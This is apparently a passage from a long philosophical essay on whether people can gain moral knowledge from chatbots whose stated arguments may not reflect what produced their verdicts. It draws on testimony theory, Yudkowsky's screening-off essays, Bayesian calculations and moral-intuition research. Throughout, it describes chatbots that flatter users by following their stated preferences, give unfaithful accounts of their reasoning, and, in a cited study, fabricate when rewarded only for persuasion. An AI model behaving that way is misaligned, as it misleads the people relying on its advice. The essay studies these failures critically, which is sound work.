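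Lackey makes a similar point about people in her best-known case. Stella, a devout creationist, teaches biology to nine- and ten-year-olds. She has read the textbooks, and she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey argues that the children can come to know this from Stella, even though she doesn't know it herself. We could add that a child asks Stella why she believes it, and she falsely answers that the fossils convinced her. The children would still have good information about human origins.

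Critics reply that the knowledge still comes from someone, namely the scientists behind the textbook. Defenders of chatbots could say the same, since a model learns from text by millions of people who understand promises. But Stella is a good source only because her creationism never affects what she tells the class. If she taught evolution to the children whose parents liked it and creation to the rest, an excellent textbook wouldn't help a child who, like a chatbot's user, couldn't tell which lesson he was getting.

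In *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book of that name, Zimmerman (2008) summarizes Lackey's view that a speaker who doesn't believe what she is saying can still pass on knowledge if her testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive. Roughly, testimony is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the speaker would not have given it had it been false. Stella's lesson meets these conditions because she follows the textbook. If the aside alone produced the chatbot's verdict, the verdict isn't sensitive, because the chatbot would have given it even if the uncle had released the user.

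Testimony can also fail to give knowledge because of the listener. Lackey imagines Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him. According to Lackey, Quinn still doesn't know that Kevin is moving, because he would have believed him despite any amount of contrary evidence. So a user who accepts every verdict from a chatbot may gain no knowledge from it, however good its record is.

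### Keeping score in ethics

Anyone can check the parrot by looking at what is in front of it. Checking a chatbot's moral record is harder, because the user has to know which of its verdicts were right, and people disagree about that. If he asks a friend to mark the chatbot's answers, he needs a reason to trust the friend's moral judgement, and then a reason to trust whoever vouches for the friend. Reductionists about testimony face the same regress when they try to check one witness by asking another.

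Researchers can begin by testing a model on cases that almost everybody agrees about, such as whether a nurse may steal a patient's painkillers. A model that gets these wrong is unreliable. But people seldom ask for advice about easy cases, and a model that handles them well may still do badly on hard ones.

Contradictions can also reveal errors in hard cases. Suppose researchers put 100 dilemmas to a model twice, changing only an aside that makes no moral difference, and the model reverses its verdict on 30 of them. If each dilemma has a right answer, one verdict in each reversed pair must be wrong. The researchers can therefore conclude, without settling any of the dilemmas, that at least 30 of the 200 verdicts, or 15%, are wrong. This method can't show that a verdict is right, though, so the model could be wrong about any number of the other 70 dilemmas, from none to all.

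For anything more positive, researchers have to decide what good moral judgement is. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes how tests of models define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about what the models can do. Asking users whether the advice was good is worse, because a chatbot that follows users' wishes will tend to look wise to them. One purpose of the roadmap for testing models that UAB described is to distinguish such a chatbot from a competent one.

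The philosopher Alison Hills is less pessimistic about finding reliable advisers. In *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), she grants that there are no accredited moral experts and that disagreement should lower our confidence in any adviser, but argues that an adviser only needs the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not about every moral question. An aunt who has watched several family sales go wrong might do. Hills also points out that moral disagreement gives us just as much reason to doubt our own judgement, so disagreement can't explain why we should prefer our own judgement to other people's.

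### Doubts about even honest moral advice

Even when an adviser is honest and has an excellent record, many philosophers think there is something odd about taking their word on a moral question. Hills uses the example of wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if you take a friend's word that animals can suffer. But if you stop eating meat only because she says it is wrong, you seem to have skipped something you should have done yourself. Hills calls a friend's moral verdict, given without reasons, "pure moral testimony."

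Hills thinks a user could gain moral knowledge in this way but would lack moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. A user who understands why he shouldn't break the promise can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in his own words. He can work out that breaking the promise would be wrong if he is told only that his uncle hasn't released him and that the loss is small, and he can say why it would be wrong if he is told only that it would be. He can also do both for a similar case, such as his sister's move. People acquire such abilities mainly by practice, just as they learn to swim by practice, so an adviser can't simply pass them on.

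Understanding why an act is right matters partly because people keep facing new cases when there is nobody to ask. It also affects how much credit a person deserves. Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought only the dutiful one's act had moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but he doesn't act on the reasons that make it right, so she thinks his act also lacks moral worth.

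The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor with good evidence recommends it has a good reason to take it, and seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the expertise in this case is the doctor's. In the moral version, the adviser understands why the act is right and the person who obeys does not, and Hills doubts that Markovits can account for that difference. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes a more modest objection. It grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best and not understanding, but argues that relying on it may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't give us understanding either.

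Hills largely accepts this for ordinary people. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to copy them. Similarly, some people should practise making their own moral judgements, and others would do better to find a good adviser and do what the adviser says. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

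Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) goes further, arguing that relying on moral testimony is no more of a problem than relying on any other kind. People do it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's parents have offered less than half of the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents for more. They know his parents would happily pay, but they ask a friend for advice because they would have to cover any shortfall themselves and don't trust themselves to be impartial. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

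The chatbot's answer comes with reasons, so it isn't pure testimony, and in that respect it may be better for the user than a friend's bare verdict. If he works through the three premises and applies them to his sister's move, he is practising the abilities that Hills describes, whatever produced the chatbot's verdict. The quality of the argument does matter, because practising with a bad rule would only train him to repeat a mistake.

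Sliwa's defence does little to help someone who simply takes the chatbot's word. Tom and Sara ask their friend because she has no stake in who pays for the wedding. When a chatbot's answer follows the user's aside, it in effect reflects his own stake. He consulted the chatbot to escape his bias, but received the same bias presented as an independent opinion.

### Whether a machine can testify

Sparrow and Flenady doubt that a chatbot can give testimony at all. Their argument runs:

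(1) To assert something is to take responsibility for it, which includes being answerable for defending it with reasons.

(2) Machines cannot be responsible for what they produce.

So machines cannot assert anything, and therefore cannot testify.

Sparrow and Flenady take premise (1) from Brandom, whose example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and says that the house is on fire. The child doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, and doesn't seem to know what follows from the words, so nobody treats the words as a real report. For premise (2), they argue that blame makes sense only for something that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that we could never tell whether a machine did, because it lacks an expressive face and body. They admit that this is controversial, but any other reason for denying that machines are responsible would serve the argument equally well.

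Some writers conclude that a machine's output is no reason to believe anything unless a human vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap, and they think we rarely notice it because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before we use it.

"No reason to believe anything" sounds too strong, given the parrot, but Sparrow and Flenady do allow people to draw conclusions from a machine's observed reliability if they accept responsibility for doing so. The person who vouches for the machine doesn't always have to be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform well over time. So on their view a faithful account of the machine's reasoning isn't strictly necessary, but somebody has to take responsibility for the result. In the laptop case it is hard to say who. The developer might vouch for the chatbot's advice in general,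 but the user was the first person to read this particular answer.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, starts from the fact that people form beliefs by talking to machines. He says he changed his views on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT. Philosophers usually deny that this is testimony because they think testimony requires a speaker who has intentions and whom others can hold to standards and trust in the sense that allows for betrayal. Freiman agrees that machines meet none of these requirements, and proposes a separate category, AI-testimony. An answer counts as AI-testimony if it states or implies a claim, an AI generated it with no human directly involved, and receiving it feels much like hearing from a person.

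Freiman's definition of knowledge gained in this way adds only that the claim must be true. Taken literally, this is too generous. If the user has a steady income, the verdict that he shouldn't break the promise is true, so he would know it from the chatbot even though the opposite aside would have produced the opposite verdict. The definition also needs a reliability condition. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hold that an AI system can give justified answers without intending or understanding anything, provided that it reliably tracks the truth.

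Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that a new category answers the practical questions. He suggests treating an AI like a human testifier, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. The obvious model for the laptop chatbot is an acquaintance who tells people what they want to hear. Most of us discount such a person's agreement but pay attention when they tell us something unwelcome, because they must have had a strong reason to say it.

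Petruzella (2025) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people often treat chatbots as speakers rather than instruments, arguing with them and accepting their corrections. Yet people dismiss what chatbots say about their own inner states, especially feelings. Petruzella objects to rejecting a whole class of statements because of the kind of thing that made them. His objection doesn't give the user a reason to believe "I concluded this because your uncle has not released you". The user can doubt that statement because models in experiments have left out influences on their answers, without assuming that machines can never describe themselves correctly.

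### When the reader adopts the argument

Much of this dispute becomes irrelevant if the user checks the argument himself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give an example of how little the speaker can matter. Whenever Sonja, a biologist, is writing a paper, Rahij jokes that she has messed up the statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij knew nothing about it and wasn't being serious, but she has learned something because she checked. However, she can learn in this way only what she has the patience and skill to check.

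On Sparrow and Flenady's account, adopting the argument also makes a person responsible for it. Suppose the user tells his uncle, "I promised, you haven't let me off, and I can afford it, so the laptop is yours." He now asserts these things himself and can defend them from memory and his bank statement. A friend might then ask why a promise should bind him when only $100 is at stake. If he can answer only that the chatbot said so, he has offered an excuse, not a justification, and hasn't really adopted the premise that the promise binds him. In a talk, *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asked whether people who trust moral testimony can pass blame, or demands for justification, back to the speaker. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, people can't pass either back to a chatbot.

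Freiman's category doesn't apply to the premises the user has checked, because he no longer believes them on the chatbot's word. Someone who cares only about reliability would ask how good a judge the user is, especially of arguments for what he already wants to do. On Bell's approach, he may use a flatterer's argument if it is good, but he shouldn't count the flatterer as a second person who agrees with him.

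### Judges who hide what decided the case

Courts have a similar problem. Judges publish reasons for their decisions, and other people rely on those reasons when making plans. Suppose a judge writes that a tenant may stay in her flat because the landlord gave notice a day late. The law does require notice by that date, so the opinion is legally correct. But the judge has overlooked late notices before, and decided for this tenant because she had a newborn baby. Another tenant, who has no baby, also receives notice a day late. She reads the opinion, turns down a settlement, and loses her home when the judge overlooks the late notice.

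The legal scholar David Shapiro argued in "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987) that having to give reasons limits judges' power, because other people can examine and attack those reasons. Judges who feel free to misstate their reasons escape much of that limit. Critics of the landlord decision, for example, would argue about dates and never mention the baby. Others reply that complete frankness may weaken public confidence in the courts, and that judges who agree on a result but not on the grounds may need vague wording to issue a joint opinion.

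In "Judicial Sincerity" (2008), Micah Schwartzman bases the duty on the idea that courts owe a justification to the people they bind. He distinguishes sincerity, which means giving only reasons one believes, from candour, which also involves disclosure. A judge who believed the late notice was sufficient could be sincere without mentioning the baby, but would not be fully candid. The opinion would properly justify the ruling to the landlord but still mislead the second tenant about her chances.

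She has one protection that the chatbot's user lacks. Sparrow and Flenady describe Brandom's account of judge-made law, in which a judge who departs from precedent must justify the departure to later judges. Another judge may therefore apply the rule about late notice simply because it is in the earlier opinion, even if it didn't decide that case. Nothing similar makes a chatbot follow an argument it gave in an earlier conversation. The user could paste the old argument into a new conversation, but his next passing remark might still affect the answer more than the argument does.

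## Whether a checked argument makes its source irrelevant

If the user checks every line of the chatbot's argument himself and finds nothing wrong, it may no longer matter that his own aside produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that once you fully understand an argument, the speaker's authority adds very little.

### Screening off

Yudkowsky's example is a sidewalk that gets slippery when a sprinkler runs. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and while it is on there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and it stays at 90% when you learn that it is also night. The hour matters only because it affects the sprinkler, so the sprinkler screens off the hour:

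P(slippery given night and sprinkler) = P(slippery given sprinkler)

The idea comes from Hans Reichenbach, who also separated discovery from justification. Weatherson's *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009) illustrates it with a detective example. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest she was there. If the detective already knows she was there during the crime, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt.

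According to Yudkowsky, an expert's opinion is like the hour. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to convince experts, so an expert's belief is a sign that a good argument exists. Someone who has the argument doesn't need the sign:

P(truth given argument and expert) = P(truth given argument)

He imagines Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, who each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first it is sensible to believe Barry and doubt Charles. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, Barry has at best a minor advantage. On this view, the laptop chatbot could be as unreliable as Charles without weakening an argument that the user has checked.

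### What an unfaithful argument does to the conditions

Yudkowsky attaches two conditions. The reader must be able to follow every step, because a technical argument they cannot follow can only impress them. The argument must also state everything the speaker took into account, including any authorities the speaker relied on.

An unfaithful argument breaks the second condition, because it omits or misreports something that produced the verdict. How much this matters depends on what that was. Suppose an aunt with long experience of family quarrels says that breaking the promise would be wrong, but gives a poor reason. She may be responding to things she has seen and can't put into words. Her verdict is then evidence beyond her argument, and a listener who considered only the argument would give her verdict too little weight. The chatbot's verdict followed the user's wish, so it adds nothing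 to the argument, and the user can safely ignore the verdict. But he can't assume, as he could with a fair-minded speaker, that the argument mentions every important consideration.

Yudkowsky's equation is about how good an argument is, but a reader sees only how good it looks, which also depends on the writer's skill. His essay also gives the example of rolling two dice. Seeing the first die doesn't normally help you guess the second, but if you know that they add up to 7 and see that the first shows 6, you know that the second shows 1. How good an argument looks is like the total, because the truth of the conclusion and the writer's skill both contribute to it. If a reader learns that the writer can make almost anything look good, he should treat the argument's appearance as weaker evidence that its conclusion is true, so facts about the source can still matter after he has read the argument.

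Yudkowsky grants that "in practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority". Better authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would give a statement about probability slightly more weight if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he made it himself. But a stronger argument can easily outweigh this advantage, and Yudkowsky has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

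In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments. A commenter in 2024 thought that many people now give it too little. A single flaw can ruin an argument, a partial check may miss it, and popular cranks are good at persuading audiences that they understand more than they do.

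### How much a partial check is worth

A simple calculation shows how the source and the check combine. Let p be the chance that an argument from this source is sound. Let s be the chance that a sound argument passes the reader's check, and f the chance that an unsound one does. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the chance that an argument is sound once it has passed is:

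P(sound given pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that p is 0.2, s is 0.95 and f is 0.3, and that the source writes 1,000 arguments. Of these, 190 of the 200 sound arguments and 240 of the 800 unsound ones pass the check, so only 44% of the 430 arguments the reader accepts are sound. The table compares this source with a better one, and a loose check with a strict one, keeping s at 0.95.

| | Better source (p = 0.6) | Weaker source (p = 0.2) |
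|---|---|---|
| Loose check (f = 0.3) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Strict check (f = 0.02) | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With a loose check, the share of accepted arguments that are unsound differs by nearly 40 percentage points between the two sources. With a strict check, about 8% of the weaker source's accepted arguments are unsound, compared with 1.4% of the better source's. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the source matters less as the check improves, but a reader who would do serious harm by acting on a bad argument has good reason to care about the remaining difference.

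A chatbot could easily be as poor as the weaker source. In the earlier example of a chatbot that always sides with the user, 80 of its 100 verdicts about breaking promises were false. Since a sound argument can't have a false conclusion, at most 20 of its 100 arguments were sound.

Unfaithfulness matters only if it affects one of the three numbers in the formula. If a model's justification omits a harmless cause, p may be as high as it would be for a faithful model. The laptop chatbot's hidden cause lowers p, and it may also raise f, because people tend to check an argument less strictly when they like its conclusion.

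The reader's estimate of p can also be wrong. *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content* reports experiments in which people changed their opinion of a source's reliability according to how expected its claims were. That is often sensible, but a user who half expects to be told to keep his promise may trust the chatbot more because it agreed with him.

Whether the argument is sound is also a different question from whether the verdict is true. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar point about scientific risk assessments, which give the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that their main argument is correct. The overall probability also depends on how likely the disaster is if the argument is flawed. Suppose an argument has a 0.44 chance of being sound and comes from a careless but honest adviser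 whose unsound arguments have true conclusions half the time. The chance that the verdict is true is then 0.44 plus half of 0.56, or 0.72. If all 20 true verdicts from the chatbot that always sides with the user come with sound arguments, then its unsound arguments all have false conclusions, and the chance that its verdict is true is only 0.44.

### Premises that nobody can check

The user may be able to check one premise strictly, such as the claim about his finances, but be unable to check another. Suppose the chatbot adds that studies show most relatives never forgive a broken promise, and he has no other evidence for it.

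*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) models this last situation. In the model, the strength of the reported evidence and the reliability of the source multiply, so a partly reliable source can change a belief only so far. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the chatbot reports correctly whether such conclusive studies exist. Otherwise it mentions them half the time, whether they exist or not. If the user starts out undecided, hearing about the studies should raise his confidence to 80%. Even more impressive studies wouldn't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the chatbot.

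People seem to reason roughly like this. Hahn and her colleagues asked 97 school students how convincing they found arguments such as one that a new drug was safe. That argument cited either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about the evidence either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Stronger evidence made more difference when the source was reliable.

### Does the reader have the argument or only his verdict on it?

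One could object that the formula leaves out the user's best evidence. Besides knowing that the argument passed his check, he remembers that his uncle never released him, and that memory supports the verdict directly.

Weatherson argues against the principle that a person's judgment screens off the evidence behind it. In a case he adapts from the philosopher David Christensen, a woman correctly deduces a conclusion from premises she knows, then hears that she has taken a drug that badly impairs people's logic. Christensen thinks she now has evidence against her conclusion. Weatherson replies that her premises still establish it. The news about the drug could weaken her case only if her judgment had replaced the premises as her evidence, and he denies that it has.

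If Weatherson is right, a user who has correctly followed a sound argument may have better support for the verdict than 0.44 suggests. But a user who has accepted an unsound argument usually feels the same way, so neither can tell by introspection which of the two he is. The formula gives the rate at which a user will be right if he accepts whatever passes a check like his, and he needs that rate to decide how much checking to do.

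### Arguments written to order

Besides the reader's care, f also depends on how the writer chose the text. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes a hypothetical auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owners bid to hire a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond. Above this he then lists the signs that favour box B, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, and leaves out every sign that favours box A. A curious inquirer would list all the signs first and then work out a probability.

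The two pages may look much alike, but only the inquirer's conclusion would have changed if the signs had been different. The arguer's conclusion depended only on who paid more, so nothing he added above it afterwards could make it a better guide to where the diamond was. In the laptop case, the user's aside plays the same role as the winning bid. The order of the verdict and reasons on the screen doesn't matter if different facts about the promise would have left the chatbot's verdict unchanged.

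If a speaker would have produced a plausible argument for either side, the fact that he produced one is almost no evidence of which side is right. In the formula, this means f equals s. Sound and unsound arguments pass equally often, so the reader's p doesn't change. Language models come close to this on everyday dilemmas, where they can write a fluent case for either option. They are further from it on extreme questions, and a chatbot would struggle to write a passable argument for selling the laptop to the stranger and then stealing the uncle's old computer.

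The content of a selected argument can still be informative. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky considers an arguer who may say only true things but needn't say everything. He compares this to a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely the coin is to favour heads depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

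- If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results, the chance is 89%.
- If the speaker always reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the chance is 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is only 6%.

The three reported flips are the same in each case. Similarly, "your uncle has not released you" is true and relevant no matter who chose to mention it. The user would be wrong to treat three reasons for keeping the promise, and none for breaking it, as a fair sample of all the reasons.

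Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually already knows the best arguments for their own side, so they have no grounds for assuming there are more they haven't seen. Suppose the user has spent a week thinking of excuses to take the $300, and the chatbot argues that he should keep his promise. He can't dismiss its argument as one-sided, because he already knows the arguments for the other side. Selection is a greater danger when someone first hears about an issue from only one side.

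A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* wrote that we really need to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply. For language models, the filter depends partly on training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially when researchers rewarded models only for changing a recipient's beliefs, whether honestly or not. Better guidance and a reward that also took honesty into account made the models better behaved and more persuasive, so persuasive text need not be deceptive. But a reader who knows only that someone selected a text for its effect should expect more unsound arguments to pass his check. If f rises from 0.3 to 0.6, 480 of the weaker source's 800 unsound arguments pass instead of 240, and the chance that an accepted argument is sound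 falls from 0.44 to 0.28.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined how people and models argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders made false statements more often than technically true but misleading ones (49% against 37%). Persuaders misled their targets without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A reader who checked the factual claims could therefore have caught a false statement in nearly all the misleading conversations. However, judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they labeled, so 51 may be an undercount. The models also appealed to general principles more than the human persuaders did, and a principle is harder to look up than a fact.

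### Staying unmoved by an argument you cannot fault

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes the case where f equals s as a reason to ignore some arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and after them the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted each other. For example, Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

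Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He now accepts what the professors say and refuses to change his mind when someone shows him a brilliant case against them. He reasons that if false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, so he should stick with his prior belief.

He applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He admits that somebody has to take strange arguments seriously, or nobody would discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

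A law student's comment on the essay gives the moral example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. Supporters of the practice had what the student calls very convincing arguments. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student can't say whether Butler's Catholicism, his bad temper or something else led him to what now seems the right answer. But this is a single case chosen with hindsight, and many people were also unmoved by good arguments against slavery.

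The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends staying unmoved on different grounds. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets out the main argument of his 2018 book:

(1) You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you can't find a flaw in an argument against it.

(2) If you know something, you should do whatever it is a decisive reason for doing.

(3) That an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

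So if you know that an argument is misleading, you should disregard it.

The ancient philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing moves illustrate (1), because people know that things move without being able to say where he went wrong. Fantl thinks the same can be true of claims about global warming, vaccines or who shot President Kennedy. As an example of (2), if you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.

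Gregory Stoutenburg explains the reasoning behind (1) in his review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. Unsurprising evidence is weak evidence, so two heads in a row hardly suggest that a coin is biased, because fair coins often land that way. Similarly, an amateur should expect to meet clever arguments that he can't refute, so meeting one should hardly change his mind. In terms of the formula, f is high for an amateur and low for an expert, so an apparently flawless argument should worry an expert more.

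The obvious objection is that this licenses dogmatism. Another reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, writing in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, calls the resulting attitude "ostrich epistemology". Fantl accepts that if many historians said on television that Washington was not the first American president, a viewer would no longer know that he was. But the reviewer points out that, on Fantl's principle, a viewer who heard that the programme was about to start should change the channel to keep his knowledge.

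The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who both know that a claim is true and then encounter the same apparently flawless argument against it. On Fantl's view, the expert might lose her knowledge while the novice kept his, which seems absurd. Fantl replies that a novice who learns that the expert found no flaw may lose his knowledge too, since he then has evidence beyond the argument itself. This seems right, because the novice can now rely on the expert's stricter check. But unlike Fantl, the reviewer thinks a novice who has no idea what experts believe should suspend judgment.

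Fantl grants that people will misuse his principle when they only think they know something, but he answers that any true conditional can be misused this way. If a dish contains no peanuts, it is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, and that is true even though a careless cook may be wrong about the dish. This reply defends the truth of the principle, but not its usefulness to someone who can't tell whether he knows, such as the laptop user. He asked the chatbot because he wasn't sure whether breaking the promise would be wrong, and he could easily mistake wanting the extra $100 for knowing that he may take it.

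The formula supports a milder policy than Fantl's or Alexander's. Even with the weaker source and an f of 0.6, passing the check raises the chance that an argument is sound from 0.20 to 0.28. The reader should become slightly more confident in the argument, unless unsound arguments convince him as often as sound ones. He can find this out only by reading some of them.

### Ways to check an argument from a doubtful source

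Reading arguments on both sides is also the simplest way to deal with selective arguments. Courts rely on it, on the theory that one side or the other will have a motive to present any piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. The user could open a new conversation and ask for the best case for taking the $300. If the chatbot can offer only the claim that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands, the case for keeping the promise looks stronger. If it asks whether the uncle still needs the laptop, the user learns of a consideration the first argument left out.

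However, real problems often have more than two options. The user could ring his uncle, mention the other offer and ask whether he would mind. Two advocates who argue only about whether to keep the promise may never suggest this.

The user can also test himself with opposing arguments, much as Alexander did by accident. Suppose he asks for arguments on both sides of ten dilemmas and finds both sides convincing for six. Opposite conclusions can't both be true, so he has accepted at least six unsound arguments and should stop thinking of his check as strict.

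The user can test whether his aside affected the verdict by repeating the conversation a few times without it and a few times with the opposite preference, as researchers do when they reverse a hint. Reading the chatbot's reasoning more closely is a poor substitute. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of models' tendency to side with the user, concludes that reasoning reduces this tendency but also masks it. On questions with right answers, the study found that models gave in to the user more often when their original answer was wrong, but they also abandoned a fair number of correct answers.

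A reversed verdict therefore doesn't show which answer is right. If the verdict stays the same, that suggests only that the aside didn't decide it, and some other detail, such as the word "uncle", might still have done so.

Arguing with the chatbot is less informative than it seems. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave in more often to rebuttals that contained more reasoning, whether or not it was correct. They were less likely to abandon correct answers than incorrect ones, so a concession is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. But if the user writes a long, fluent defence of taking the money and the chatbot agrees with him, he has learned little about his promise.

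He can also consult other sources, if they are independent. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, there is an 84% chance that they are right. If both just follow the user's aside, they will always agree, and the second adviser adds nothing. Different chatbots may have learned from much of the same text and may share a tendency to please. A cousin who hears only the facts, and not what the user hopes to do, is likely to give him a better second opinion than three more chatbots that have read the aside.

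## Judging moral premises against contrary intuitions

A cousin who hasn't read the user's aside may judge the chatbot's argument more fairly than he does, but she too has to ask whether its rule about promises seems true. Mathematicians don't need to ask whether an axiom seems true when they check a proof. A computer program can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, and if someone doubts an axiom, the proof still shows what the axiom implies.

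A moral argument is meant to show that its conclusion is true, and normally at least one of its premises is a moral claim. The uncle hasn't released the user from his promise, and the user would lose $100, but these facts imply nothing about what the user ought to do without a rule about promises. He can only ask how plausible that rule seems, usually by trying it on different cases, and he may find a case where it implies something he can't believe.

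### A harmless act that seems wrong

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made one such case famous. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reprint his story. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex once, out of curiosity. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people say at once that this was wrong, but there is a simple argument that it wasn't:

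(1) An act that harms no one and to which everyone involved consents is not wrong.

(2) What Julie and Mark did harmed no one, and both consented.

So what they did was not wrong.

The argument is valid. But a reader who is sure that the act was wrong can use that judgment as a premise:

(1) What Julie and Mark did was wrong.

(2) It harmed no one, and both consented.

So some acts that harm no one, and to which everyone involved consents, are wrong.

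This argument is valid too. The philosopher G. E. Moore used the same reversal against sceptics. David Hume's principles seemed to imply that nobody could know that a pencil exists. In lectures in 1910 and 1911, Moore replied that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed, so at least one of the principles had to be false. He was more certain that he knew this than that Hume's principles were true.

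The principle about consent, the description of the act as harmless, and the verdict that it was wrong can't all be true, but logic doesn't settle which of them to give up. If a reader gives the principle a probability of p and the description a probability of q, the chance that both are true is at least p + q − 1, so the chance that the act was wrong is at most 2 − p − q. Two readers can doubt different claims and both be consistent. A reader who is 90% sure of both the principle and the description can be at most 20% sure that the act was wrong. Another reader, who is 90% sure of the description and 95% sure that the act was wrong, can be at most 15% sure of the principle.

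Moore's reversal is only as reliable as the confidence behind it. A slave owner in 1800 could have rejected any argument for abolition because he was surer that slavery was permissible than of any premise about human equality. Everyone in Moore's lecture room could confirm that the pencil existed by looking at it. The slave owner's neighbours might have agreed with him too, but their agreement would have been weaker evidence, because most of them had grown up with slavery and some profited from it.

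### How many people have no reason

Haidt and his colleagues used the siblings' story to argue that people don't reach moral judgments by reasoning. They interviewed about 30 American students and challenged every reason they gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. Only 20% of the students said at the start that what the siblings did was OK, and only 32% at the end. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He thought a flash of disgust had produced the students' verdict and they had looked for reasons afterwards.

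Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer averaged 25, and the claim that nobody close to them would suffer averaged 20. These students rejected the description of the act as harmless, so they could condemn it without giving up the principle about consent.

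The researchers then interviewed 28 students as Haidt had, and 21 disapproved of the act. An interviewer told 19 of the 21 that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 changed their verdict, but most withdrew the reasons they had given. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong, which makes them look dumbfounded. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer asked 17 of them about the inconsistency, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they should answer as if the act were harmless.

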